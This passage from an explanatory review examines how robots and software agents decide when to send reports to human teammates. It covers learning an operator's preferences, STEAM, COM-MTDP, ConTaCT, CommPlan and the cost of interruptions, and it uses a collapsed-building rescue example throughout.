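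Chitnis and colleagues use a standard method called ε-greedy, in which the robot sends a random fact with probability ε and otherwise follows its plan. (This ε is unrelated to the one that models stale beliefs.) The probability starts at 1, so every message is random at first, and falls exponentially to about 0.01 over the first 20 runs. It drops by about a fifth per run, so the robot makes roughly five runs' worth of random choices over that period.

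These choices can lose the robot many points. In the example with four types of object, a robot loses 10 points for each report below the threshold. A robot that knows the operator's logarithmic rule earns about 2.14 points in a whole run, so one such report cancels the points from nearly five such runs. The search itself is unaffected, because the robot's movements follow the plan whatever it sends.

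Choosing at random is also wasteful, since the robot is as likely to send its hundredth report about rubble as its first about a valve. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) instead used Thompson sampling to choose among four kinds of exercise message. The algorithm draws one set of preferences that is plausible given the data so far and acts as though it were correct, so it experiments most with the kinds of message whose appeal is most uncertain.

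### Two simulated searches

In the first of the 2018 tasks, the robot searches a grid for objects of several types and has to recover all of them. It loses 1 point for moving one square, 5 for testing whether a square holds a particular type, and 20 for recovering an object, or 100 if it tries to recover a type that isn't there. Testing first therefore loses fewer points on average unless the robot is more than 95% sure the type is there. As a result, the robot tests often, and each test gives it something to report, such as "there is no T3 here".

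In the second task, a simulated robot arm searches for objects that can lie anywhere on several tables. The penalties are the same as in the first task, but one look covers every object in the camera's cone of view. Each table is a zone, and the robot reports whether an object is in a zone. The operator's weights apply to zones instead of types, which would suit someone who cares most about one room of a burning building.

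Chitnis and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of size and scoring rule. The robot already knew the operator's score function, so these trials tested its planning but not its learning.

| Task | Reports per step, f = gain | f = square | f = logarithm | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 × 4, 1 object | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 4.7–6.2 |
| Grid, 4 × 4, 5 objects | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 5.7–6.7 |
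| Grid, 6 × 6, 5 objects | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 23.6–24.1 |
| Arm, 5 zones, 5 objects | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 0.4 |
| Arm, 5 zones, 10 objects | 1.12 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Arm, 10 zones, 10 objects | 1.56 | 0.71 | 1.70 | 39.7–48.4 |

The squared rule produced the fewest reports in every setting and the logarithm the most. On the small grid with five objects, the robot reported at one step in five under the squared rule, one in four when the score equalled the gain, and almost one in three under the logarithm. The total scores in that setting were 33,222 for the squared rule, 715 when the score equalled the gain, and 91 for the logarithm, but they are on different scales and can't be compared to tell which rule serves an operator best.

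Some of the figures for the arm are above 1, although the model allows only one fact per step. Chitnis and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the robot sent several facts after seeing several objects in one look.

The exponential growth in planning time comes mainly from the number of places. On the small grid, increasing the number of objects from one to five made little difference. For the arm, going from 5 zones to 10 multiplied the planning time by about 24 when the score equalled the gain. If every five extra zones did the same, a building with 20 zones would need nearly eight hours of planning. Chitnis and colleagues give no figures for a simpler robot, such as one that sends any fact above the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much planning ahead helps.

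The learning tests were smaller, with five trials per curve. In both tasks the robot learned to send reports that scored well. In one variation, the experimenters changed the operator's weights partway through, and the robot's reports became good again after a new period of exploration. In another, the operator took off points for reports at two successive steps. The robot could learn this once its planning state and stored examples included its recent messages.

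The remedy for a change in weights is to raise ε again, but the test with changing weights does not address how the robot would find out that a change has happened. Either the operator has to announce it or the robot has to infer it from a series of bad predictions. The published algorithm also never discards old scores. If the operator's priorities change after 20 runs, about half of the stored scores will still be out of date 20 runs later.

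### A formula in place of a person

The "human" in all of these tests was a formula that scored reports by weighted entropy, the same assumption built into the network's inputs. The tests show that the robot can recover preferences of this form, but not that people have them.

The formula also supplied a score at every step. An operator who rated one message a minute would need an hour and 40 minutes to provide 100 scores, enough for a single batch. The operator also couldn't sensibly rate the robot's decision to stay silent, because they wouldn't know what it had kept back.

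More elaborate stand-ins for people also have problems. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on interactions with 1,000 imaginary people, played by a language model. When the same model played the user in a test, the assistant's choice between speaking and staying silent matched the user's wishes 88% of the time. When two other language models played the user, the figure fell to 40% and 55%.

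### Choices and corrections

Scores are only one way for a robot to learn what someone wants. *Pack It My Way* (2026) describes earlier work that combines demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. In a comparison, the operator picks the better of two reports, $A$ and $B$. A common model of the choice is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are what the reports are worth to the operator. If $A$ is worth two points more, the operator picks it about 88% of the time. Picking is usually easier than giving consistent numbers, and the operator can do it before the mission, when a dull report costs little. The drawback is that only the difference between the two values counts, so adding five points to both changes nothing. The robot can learn to rank its reports this way, but not whether any of them is worth sending, unless silence is one of the options.

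A correction gives the robot more information, because the person describes what should change. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot arm updated its estimate of what a person wanted after each correction, given in ordinary language. By the end of the sequence of corrections, it had learned the person's goal, and participants rated it above the alternatives on all five questions. But participants had the advantage of seeing the arm's current movement next to the ideal one, whereas an operator outside a collapsed building has no ideal set of reports to compare with the robot's.

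Ray, Pandey and Ahmed come closer to the reporting problem in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*. Their method uses a small amount of input to infer which places an operator wants information about, which is much like learning the weights for zones. Most methods use only one format of feedback, according to *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026). For reports, a mixture of choices before the mission and corrections during it seems more sensible.

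### Assistants with real users

The larger studies with real users involve assistants on phones and wearable devices rather than search robots, but these assistants also have to choose when to speak and what to say. One of the studies tests whether it is enough to ask people at the start what they want to hear.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The other three received a daily message encouraging them to move more. A random draw chose the messages for one of these groups, a fixed rule based on a survey of what kept users from exercising chose them for another, and a learning algorithm chose them for the third. The algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day, and learned from how many steps the person took over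 the next 24 hours.

The analysis covered 7,711 people, who had averaged about 5,600 steps a day. In the first month, the learning group gained 296 more daily steps than the group without messages, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the survey group. The survey-based messages did no better than random ones. Some required pavements or stairs that people didn't have nearby. In the second month, the learning group's lead over the random and survey groups shrank to 147 and 135 steps, small enough to be due to chance. Its lead over the group without messages was still 210 steps.

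This is decent evidence that learning from results can beat a questionnaire, at least for a while. But the algorithm learned from how much people walked, with little influence from their optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a rescue robot has no comparable measure of whether a report helped. The algorithm also chose 20–30% of its messages at random throughout the study, whereas the 2018 robot ended at about 1%. A fitness app user can ignore a poor message, but an operator in the middle of a rescue might not put up with so many.

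Spoken feedback can make learning quicker. In *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 20 people recorded 92 hours of their daily lives with wearable cameras and phones, then marked the moments when they would have wanted help. A language model turned their spoken comments into rules. For example, if someone said they didn't care about the buses at a certain stop, the assistant would no longer show the timetable when they walked past. Such rules cut unwanted messages by 5.8% and raised the F1 score, which accounts for both unwanted and missed messages, by 5.1%. Unlike a number, one remark can cover a whole class of messages and include a condition. But it can't reveal an interest in something the assistant has never mentioned. Yang and colleagues note that people may not mark a reminder to get up from their desk as something they want, yet find it acceptable once they see it. An operator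 may likewise not know that a fact is useful until the robot has sent it.

The evidence that users notice the difference is weaker. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, 34 people compared pairs of messages for everyday situations and preferred the personalized one 62% of the time. Those messages drew on the preferences of simulated people, so the result is weak evidence of how well an assistant can learn a real person's preferences. The same participants then rated ten messages each. An assistant that adapted to their ratings scored higher on trust, comfort and satisfaction than one that didn't. Each group had only about 11 people, so Xuan and colleagues treat this result as descriptive.

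People also tire of giving feedback. Song and colleagues asked people to complete a survey of about five minutes every day for four weeks, and 54 of the 93 who enrolled took part actively. The participants rated messages that a language model had tailored to them well above fixed ones. It made little difference whether Thompson sampling or the language model had chosen the kind of message.

Preferences can also shift within a single mission. *Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (Barber, Abich and colleagues, 2018) describes a US Army experiment in which soldiers watched for threats in a simulated city while requesting reports from a robot in another part of it. They could ask for text or an image, with new information available every ten seconds. Three-quarters of them quickly settled on one format, but how often they wanted a report depended on how hard their own task was. A robot could probably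 learn the format once and keep to it. But if it learned during a quiet hour how often to report, it would need to detect when the operator became busy.

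## Speaking when the team gains more than the message costs

Chitnis and colleagues judge a report by how it changes the operator's belief. Researchers who study teams of software agents usually judge it by how it changes the team's work, and their agents send a message only if the team can expect to do better overall as a result.

### What teammates owe each other

The approach began as an attempt to weigh a teammate's duty to share information against the effort of communicating it. Around 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a theory of joint intentions, which describes what agents commit themselves to when they do something together. They contrasted a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by obeying the signs but have no common goal. Because drivers in a convoy share a goal, one who learns that the road ahead is closed must tell the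 others rather than just turn off.

Tambe summarizes the theory's main definition in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). The members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they all believe they haven't reached it, all want to reach it, and will each hold on to it until the whole team knows that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member who privately discovers that one of these is true may stop working towards the goal, but must then try to make the discovery a mutual belief, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

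Suppose the robot has agreed with the operator to clear the north corridor for the medics. Under the theory, the robot must tell the operator when it has moved the last beam, when the roof comes down and closes the corridor for good, or when it finds the person in a room the medics can reach another way. The theory doesn't require it to report the state of the lamps.

Tambe took up the theory after a series of failures in 1995 and 1996 among simulated helicopter pilots. Programmers had written the pilots' coordination rules case by case. One commander broke off a fight and flew home without its company. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told no one, so the company planned a long detour to avoid it. A duty to report the end of a shared goal would have prevented both failures, but not a third, in which a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report.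 For such cases, Tambe added separate rules that let the others infer that a teammate had dropped out.

The duty also doesn't cover facts that the team needs for its next step. If scouts announce only that they have finished scouting, the company can move forward but can't choose good positions, because it doesn't know where the enemy is. Tambe's program therefore lets a designer list the information each step needs from the one before, and an agent adds that information to its message.

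### Putting a price on the duty

Telling the team about every such event takes a great many messages. In Tambe's program, STEAM, an agent first compares the cost of the message with the likely cost of silence. Let $B$ be the team's reward for ending a shared goal smoothly. If the agent sends the fact, the team gets $B - C_c$, where $C_c$ is the message cost. If it stays silent, there is a probability $\tau$ that some teammates don't know the fact, and their mistakes then cost the team $C_{mt}$. The expected reward from silence is $B - \tau C_{mt}$, so the agent should speak when

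$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c.$$

As an invented example, suppose the north corridor has collapsed and the medics will lose 10 minutes of rescue time if they don't know. There is a 30% chance that they didn't hear it fall, and a message takes one minute. If the robot stays silent, they lose an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, so the robot should report. If the corridor fell in full view of the door and the chance that they missed it is only 5%, the expected loss is half a minute, and the robot should say nothing. If the radio works only at the door, a six-minute round trip away, the robot should keep working even when the chance is 30%.

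STEAM rated these quantities only as low, medium or high. To estimate $\tau$, it assumed that teammates in the same place see the same things. But when a robot is alone in a building, the operator can see almost nothing that it sees, so $\tau$ is close to 1 for most of its findings. The rule then reduces to whether a mistake would cost more than the message.

A second version of the rule covers an agent that isn't sure the goal has ended. If $\delta$ is the probability that it has, and $C_n$ is the cost of a false alarm, the agent should speak when

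$$\delta\,\tau\,C_{mt} > C_c + (1-\delta)\,C_n.$$

Suppose dust hides the corridor and the robot thinks there is only a one in two chance that it has collapsed. If moving the medics for nothing would waste 4 minutes, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 3, so the robot shouldn't announce a collapse. Tambe's agents can also warn of a possible threat to the plan. A warning causes no false alarm, though it helps the team less than a definite report. Here it would be worth sending if it reduced the benefit by less than half a minute on average.

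Tambe tested the rule in a commercial battlefield simulator by comparing three versions of a helicopter company. The cautious version sent every message the theory required, the reckless one sent messages only when a mistake would be very serious, and the balanced one followed the rule. The cautious pilots sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced ones to do the same job, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless company got stuck on the way to the battle because it left out a message of medium importance that its members almost certainly needed. In a second task, escorting troop transports, a reckless team managed with one or two messages but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

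The balanced pilots also sent fewer messages when Tambe raised the message cost, and more in poor visibility, when they could no longer assume that everyone had seen a landmark. All of these pilots were programs, so the tests don't show how a person would have coped with the messages. Human pilots did define the missions, and they gave the teams favourable reviews after about ten exercises.

### A general model of a team that can talk

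STEAM's rule is quick to apply, but it doesn't show how far the result falls short of the best possible. To measure that, Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), added messages to the Dec-POMDP. Their model, COM-MTDP, divides each step of the task into four parts. Every agent makes an observation and updates its belief, chooses a message to send, updates its belief again from the messages it receives, and then acts. The team's reward for the step is

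$$R(s,a,\sigma) = R_A(s,a) + R_\Sigma(s,\sigma), \qquad R_\Sigma \le 0,$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the team's actions and $\sigma$ its messages. The second term is never positive, so a message can only pay for itself by changing what somebody does. Mutual belief, which joint intentions theory treats as something teammates owe each other, has no value of its own here. (Some later planners do add a reward for changing a teammate's beliefs.)

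The value of sending a fact is then a difference between two expectations:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \,\Big|\, \text{send}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \,\Big|\, \text{stay silent}\Big].$$

The rewards already include the message cost, so the agent should send the fact whenever $\Delta$ is at least zero.

For example, suppose rooms 1 and 2 are near the north door and rooms 3 and 4 are near the south door. The person is equally likely to be in any of them, the medics are waiting at the north door, and being at the wrong door loses 10 minutes. The robot finds room 1 empty. If it says nothing, the medics stay where they are and are at the wrong door with probability 2/3, an expected loss of 6.7 minutes. If it reports that room 1 is empty, the operator moves them south and the expected loss falls to 3.3 minutes. The report saves 3.3 minutes, so it is worth sending if the message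 takes one minute of the team's time. If the robot had found room 3 empty instead, the medics would have stayed at the north door with or without the report, so it would have saved no time, even though it would have reduced the operator's entropy by the same amount.

### Why free messages make planning easier

Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages are free, no policy does better than telling everyone everything. A team that shares every observation can always match a team that uses a cleverer rule, even one that includes silence or lies. Each member can work out which messages that rule would have produced, ignore the rest of what they know, and act as the other team would have acted.

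The proof relies on messages that arrive instantly and intact, and on teammates who remember every message and can ignore any of them without effort. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the second belief update could also represent noise, delay or cognitive burden. The guarantee would then no longer hold, because an operator who has received 200 reports can't act as though only the three important ones had arrived.

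Free messages also make it much easier to find the best plan. The table shows how hard this is, depending on what the team can observe and what messages cost.

| | Each agent sees the whole state | Together, the agents see the whole state | Even together, the agents see only part of it | The agents observe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
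| Messages at any cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

Each label names a class of problems, and a "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. Any problem in P has an algorithm that solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP problems, an algorithm can at least check a proposed solution that quickly. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time to solve, and for NEXP problems even checking a solution may take exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm solves every NEXP problem in polynomial time.

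The damaged building belongs in the third column because the robot and the operator together still don't know everything about it. If reporting carried no penalty, the two could pool what they knew after every step and plan as one agent. This is the ordinary POMDP problem, which is PSPACE-complete. Otherwise, each has to plan for everything the other might have seen. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, an agent can have 2,046 histories and therefore $2^{2046}$ possible policies. The team has to find the best pair of policies, one for each agent.

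The problem is as hard with costly messages as with none, because the second row covers messages too costly ever to send, which makes the silent problem a special case of it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) likewise found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any of the classes they studied. They also showed that when agents can send messages, exchanging their own observations is enough for optimal control. So in theory, a robot never needs to give its teammate orders, as long as the teammate can work out what follows from the facts.

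Orders can carry information too. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents exchange suggested actions instead of observations. Someone who hears "send the medics to the south door" can rule out every belief under which that would be bad advice. On standard test problems, teams performed nearly as well as if they had shared all their information, provided the suggestions ruled out enough beliefs. But the receiver has to know how the sender plans, which is a lot to ask of an operator.

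### How well the rules of duty perform

Pynadath and Tambe used their model to test the older rules on a small problem with two helicopters. An escort flies ahead and can destroy a hidden enemy radar. The transport behind it can't, so it flies low at half speed until it knows that the radar is gone. It may see the escort destroy the radar, or the escort may tell it. Pynadath and Tambe varied the message cost and how easily the transport could see the radar's destruction, each in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, for a total of 121 versions of the problem.

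They compared four rules with a "locally optimal" one, under which the escort calculates the exact value of $\Delta$ when it destroys the radar. Under one of the four, which Nicholas Jennings used in 1995, the escort always announces that a shared goal has been achieved. Under another, it never sends a message. The other two are STEAM with a low and a medium cost of miscoordination.

| Rule | Average loss of reward | Largest loss |
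|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low $C_{mt}$ | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium $C_{mt}$ | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling and never telling did equally badly on average. Always telling did worst when message costs were high and the transport could usually see for itself, while never telling did worst when costs were low and the transport couldn't. The averages weight every version of the problem equally, so they don't predict how a rule would do in a particular mission. But STEAM lost at most about half as much as the simpler rules, which is good evidence that even a rough estimate of cost and benefit helps.

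STEAM still sent too many messages in some conditions. With the medium setting, the escort kept announcing the radar's destruction when the message cost was high and the transport was unlikely to see it happen. Tambe had noticed the same behavior in a realistic helicopter simulation in 1997 and treated it as an exception, but the new results showed it was a general tendency.

This happens because STEAM uses the same penalty for a mistake throughout the flight. If the transport has $d$ squares left to fly, it needs $2d$ steps near the ground and $d$ at normal height, so the news saves it $d$ steps. Early in the flight the message is worth sending even if sending it carries a high penalty, but near the destination it's worth very little. A rescue robot with a fixed list of important facts would make the same error, for example by interrupting the operator to say that the north corridor is open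 when the medics are already carrying the person out through the south door.

A search through all possible policies found one that did better than the locally optimal rule in cases where the transport could usually see the radar destroyed. The escort waits one step, watches how fast the transport is moving, and speaks only if the transport is still flying low. Nobody had programmed the escort to infer what a teammate knows from what the teammate does. The gain was small, 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most, and the search took more than 150 minutes, whereas the locally optimal rule took under five seconds. A robot inside a building couldn't use this method unless it could see the medics or hear them on the radio.

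Evaluating messages one at a time can do more harm when facts matter only in combination. Suppose three rooms are near the north door and two are near the south door, and the robot has found two of the northern rooms empty. Reporting either room alone leaves the operator evenly split between the doors, so the medics stay where they are and the report has no value. Reporting both moves the medics south and saves 3.3 minutes, but a robot that values each fact separately would report neither.

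### Deciding in the middle of a task

*Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) introduced DEC-COMM, an algorithm that avoids that problem by putting an agent's whole history of observations into each message. The team first computes a joint plan as though messages were free. During the task, each agent tracks the joint beliefs the team might hold, given only what everyone knows, and bases its actions on them. It shares its observations only when doing so would improve the team's expected performance by more than the message costs.

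The agents stay perfectly coordinated because none of them acts on private information. But this means that a robot which sees that its corridor is blocked can't turn round until it has reported the fact, even if nobody else was going to use that corridor. Unhelkar and Shah (2016), in *ConTaCT*, remove this restriction. Their algorithm is for urgent tasks in places where the map may be wrong but actions reliably do what they should. Whenever an agent learns something new, it estimates the team's reward from three choices:

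- $\alpha$, if it keeps to its current plan;
- $\beta$, if it changes its own plan and tells no one, at the risk of poor coordination;
- $\gamma$, if it tells the team and everyone replans, at the price of a message.

The agent picks the option with the largest value. In a tie, it prefers keeping the old plan to replanning privately, and replanning privately to sending a message. To estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the agent keeps a model of each teammate's map, position and plan. When a teammate has sent nothing, the agent simulates what that teammate would have seen and done.

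Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot is taking a stretcher along the north corridor to meet the medics, and finds rubble. Digging through takes 20 minutes, so $\alpha = -20$. The southern route takes 8, but if the robot switches without telling the medics, they wait in the wrong place and lose another 15, so $\beta = -23$. If it switches and sends a one-minute message, $\gamma = -9$, so it reports the rubble. If it weren't meeting anyone, $\beta$ would be $-8$ and it would take the southern route without sending a message. Under DEC-COMM it would have to choose between digging and sending a message that helps nobody else.

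Unhelkar and Shah tested ConTaCT on simulated first responders who all had to reach a person before a deadline. On average, a fifth of the squares in each grid were obstacles, and the responders' maps were wrong about 30% of the squares. Each message contained the sender's whole map, position and route. Unhelkar and Shah compared ConTaCT with silent teams and with teams that, like DEC-COMM's, could replan only after telling the others. The table gives the share of successful rescues and the total number of messages across all trials, at a message cost of 1.

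| Grid | Trials | ConTaCT | Always tell before replanning | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 2 responders | 50 | 84%, 5 messages | 86%, 45 messages | 84% |
| 10 × 10, 5 responders | 50 | 70%, 32 messages | 78%, 95 messages | 52% |
| 25 × 25, 5 responders | 20 | 35%, 21 messages | 40%, 53 messages | 35% |

Unhelkar and Shah conclude that ConTaCT performs about as well as always communicating, with more than 60% fewer messages. It did much better than never communicating on the middle grid but no better on the other two, so the evidence that its messages help comes from only one setting.

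By the paper's own scoring, the comparison with always telling is also less favourable than it looks, because each message loses 1 point and each missed deadline loses a million. On the middle grid, the teams whose members always told the others sent 63 more messages but completed four more rescues, which is a much better result under that scoring. Four rescues out of 50 could easily be luck, but the difference was in the same direction on all three grids.

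The gap on the middle grid remained when there was no penalty for sending messages. ConTaCT's teams then sent 43 messages and succeeded 70% of the time, while the others sent 112 and succeeded 78% of the time. If ConTaCT's teams had judged the value of each message perfectly, they would have done at least as well as teams that shared everything. The most likely explanation is that each responder uses an inaccurate map to judge the value of a fact. An obstacle that seems far from a teammate's route may matter a few minutes later, when the teammate runs into something else and has to turn. A rescue robot that sends only what is useful under the current plan could make the same error.

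The responders were programs that knew each other's starting points, goals and methods of planning. Unhelkar and Shah suggest that human teammates would especially welcome fewer messages, but they didn't test this. Unhelkar later helped develop CommPlan, a planner for robots with human partners.

### When the robot knows less about its teammate

A robot is unlikely to know exactly how an operator plans. In *To Share or Not to Share?* (2014), Amir, Grosz and Stern study the "single agent in a team decision problem", where one agent has learned something and must decide whether and when to share it. They change the usual assumptions about how much teammates know about each other's plans and possible observations. Their method combines a Markov decision process with a probabilistic recipe tree, a branching list of the ways a teammate might carry out a task and the probability of each.

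Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, had developed such trees for the broader question of whether to help a partner when helping takes time or other resources and may not work. Telling someone a fact is one kind of help. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the operator will send the medics through the north corridor, and a 40% chance that the operator will wait for a crane to lift the roof. News that the corridor is blocked saves 10 minutes in the first case and nothing in the second, so the expected saving is 6 minutes. If the medics won't leave for another five minutes, the robot can look round the next corner before reporting, but after that the news quickly becomes less useful.

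*To Share or Not to Share?* reports that the new method did better than an earlier one that ignored timing, and compared favourably with a Dec-POMDP solution that used knowledge of everything the agents might observe. This is encouraging for human-robot teams, where nobody could list everything an operator might see or hear.

Sometimes the robot can adapt to its teammate instead of correcting them. The planner in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023) models each partner's beliefs about which plans will work and about what the other believes. When the partners' beliefs differ, the robot can change its own actions, explain whether a plan is feasible, announce its intentions or ask a question. If the operator wrongly believes that the south corridor is blocked, the robot might just bring the person out through the north.

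### Teammates who have never met

The hardest case is ad hoc teamwork, in which the robot has never worked with its teammate before. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) studies a robot that fetches tools for a worker without knowing which workstation the worker is walking to. The robot can watch the worker or ask whether the destination is one of a certain set of stations. It asks questions rather than reporting facts, but it still has to weigh the value of a message against its cost.

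Asking helps only when the robot has to choose between different actions and the worker's movements haven't yet revealed the destination. In one of the paper's examples, the worker's movements could fit either of two destinations for up to five steps. A robot that has to choose its direction by the fourth step might gain from asking at step four or five. A robot that starts elsewhere and doesn't have to choose until step seven should never ask, because by then it will have seen which destination the worker is heading for.

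That calculation uses the longest time the worker could remain ambiguous, which may be very unlikely. Macke and colleagues therefore calculate the expected time. Let $E(s)$ be the average number of steps before a worker who is heading for station 2, and is now in state $s$, makes a move that a worker heading for station 1 would never make. Then

$$E(s) = 1 + \sum_{a \in A_1(s)} \pi_2(a \mid s)\,E(s'),$$

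where $A_1(s)$ is the set of moves that fit station 1, $\pi_2(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the worker makes move $a$ on the way to station 2, and $s'$ is the state that follows. If half of the worker's moves at every step are revealing, $E = 1 + E/2$, which gives two steps. From these times the robot estimates how many steps it would waste without an answer and how many with one. It asks the best available question if the difference is greater than the cost of asking.

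They ran 100 simulated cases on a 20 × 20 grid with 50 workstations and five toolboxes. Each question carried a penalty of half a step, plus an extra penalty for each station it mentioned. When the extra penalty was zero, the method did about as well as simpler rules of thumb. As the extra penalty rose, the method did much better than those rules, and it asked 23% fewer questions when the penalty reached half a step per station. It needed several hours of calculation for each layout beforehand, then about nine seconds per case. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, criticize it and similar methods for using so many resources and being hard to adapt when the team changes.

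Macke and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to a robot that shares its beliefs. The robot would then check whether the operator has to make a choice before learning the fact some other way. An operator who can't see the building won't learn it another way, so the timing depends mostly on when the operator must next make a decision. If the medics leave in ten minutes, the robot can search two more rooms and send everything in one report.

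The worker in these simulations was a program that always took a shortest route and answered truthfully. None of the tests of STEAM, COM-MTDP or ConTaCT included a human teammate either, so the researchers always chose the penalty for sending a message. Macke and colleagues note that a physician would rather not have to talk to a robot while working, but their half-step penalty for starting a question isn't a measurement of how much an interruption disrupts a physician's work.

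## Treating human attention as the scarce resource

A robot can send "no one is in room 3" in a fraction of a second, using hardly any bandwidth. The operator then has to stop what they are doing, read the message, work out whether it changes anything and remember where they were. If the operator is talking to the medics at that moment, the report may do more harm than good. A planner that accounts only for transmission time and bandwidth will therefore send too many messages.

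Laboratory work on interruptions supports this. In *Controlling Interruptions*, Dabbish and Kraut (2004) put pairs of people in separate rooms. The helper played a video game about catching people who jump from a burning building, while the asker tried to identify a picture that slowly appeared over four minutes. The asker could send the helper up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the picture. Each question covered the helper's screen for at least five seconds, during which the helper could not save anyone. Asking all 20 questions would have taken at least 100 of the helper's 240 seconds.

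In some rounds, the asker had a display that showed how busy the helper was. Askers used it to pick quiet moments only when the two players shared a reward, and the helpers then did better at their game. A live copy of the helper's screen distracted askers from their own task, while a row of icons showing the number of jumpers worked about as well and distracted them less. Designers can give a robot the team's goal from the start, so motivation need not be a problem. But a robot inside a collapsed building can't see the operator, so the operator's console would have to signal how busy the operator is.

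In 2004 Jean MacMillan, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty used the term "communication overhead" for the burden of talking in human teams, which they called "the hidden cost of team cognition." On the podcast MindWorks, Serfaty and Nancy Cooke, a professor of human systems engineering, discussed good teams that talked less than poor ones. Their members knew each other's roles and mentioned only what was important.

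However, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) found in *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* that coordination predicted the success of management teams, but overload did not. A robot that withholds reports to spare its operator could therefore do more harm by weakening coordination than it prevents by reducing overload. Marlow and colleagues (2018) cite earlier findings that teams do better when members share information only they have, and most of what a search robot has to report is of this kind. In their own study, the quality of communication mattered more than the quantity, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*. But quality made a difference only in teams that met face to face or already knew each other, and an operator working with a new robot by radio meets neither condition.

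### A message cost that fades

Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a planner called CommPlan that accounts for the burden on the human. They tested it in a mock kitchen where a person and a robot arm prepare four meals together. The person makes the sandwiches and the robot pours the juice, but they can't both work at the same spot at once. The robot can see the person's hand and the cups, but not where the person intends to go next.

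CommPlan includes that hidden goal in the state of a POMDP. The robot keeps a probability for each of five places the person might be heading, and updates these probabilities as the person moves or speaks. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses its movements and messages together to get the best expected result for the team after subtracting the penalty for sending messages.

To do this, the robot needs to predict how the person will behave. Unhelkar and colleagues recorded three people doing the task without messages and used 12 of these recordings to learn how people choose their next goal. They added the effects of messages by hand, because collecting that data would have meant letting a robot with poor judgement talk to people, which could damage their trust in it.

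The main addition is compliance, the probability that a message changes what the person does, which depends on the message and when the robot sends it. Asking the person to make the next sandwich at location 2 has an effect only while they are at the pantry picking up ingredients. If the robot announces that it is going to location 3, the person will probably avoid that spot. The robot can also ask where the person is going. In the model, the person answers 90% of the time and 90% of the answers the robot hears are correct, so a question gets a correct answer about 81% of the time.

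The message cost depends on how long ago the robot last spoke. If $t$ is the time since its last message and $h$ is the length of the interruption interval, the cost during that interval is

$$C(t) = \rho_a \exp\!\Big[\Big(1-\frac{t}{h}\Big)\ln \rho_b\Big] = \rho_a\,\rho_b^{\,1-t/h},$$

and afterwards it stays at $\rho_a$. In the kitchen, $\rho_a = 1$, $\rho_b = 15$ and $h = 3$ seconds. A second message sent immediately after the first costs 15 points. After 1.5 seconds it costs $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and after 3 seconds it costs 1. (Unhelkar and colleagues call $\rho_b$ the maximum cost, but that is true only when $\rho_a$ is 1. Otherwise the maximum is $\rho_a\rho_b$.)

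If a search robot used the same numbers and had three facts to report, sending them one second apart would incur a penalty of 1 + 6.1 + 6.1 = 13.2 points. The penalty would be 3 points if the robot left three seconds between them, and 1 point if it put them all in one message. The formula rightly discourages bursts, but it penalizes a long message no more than a short one. This didn't matter in the kitchen, where the robot had only six short sentences to choose from. A search robot would learn to save up its findings and send the operator a list, so its penalty should also grow with message length.

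The formula also leaves out everything the person hears from anyone other than the robot. If a medic called the operator one second ago, the operator is probably no more ready for a message than if the robot had called, but the formula would give the robot's message only the minimum penalty. Unhelkar and colleagues present the formula as one option, and note that the hidden part of the state could include the person's attention or workload.

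### Fifteen people in a kitchen

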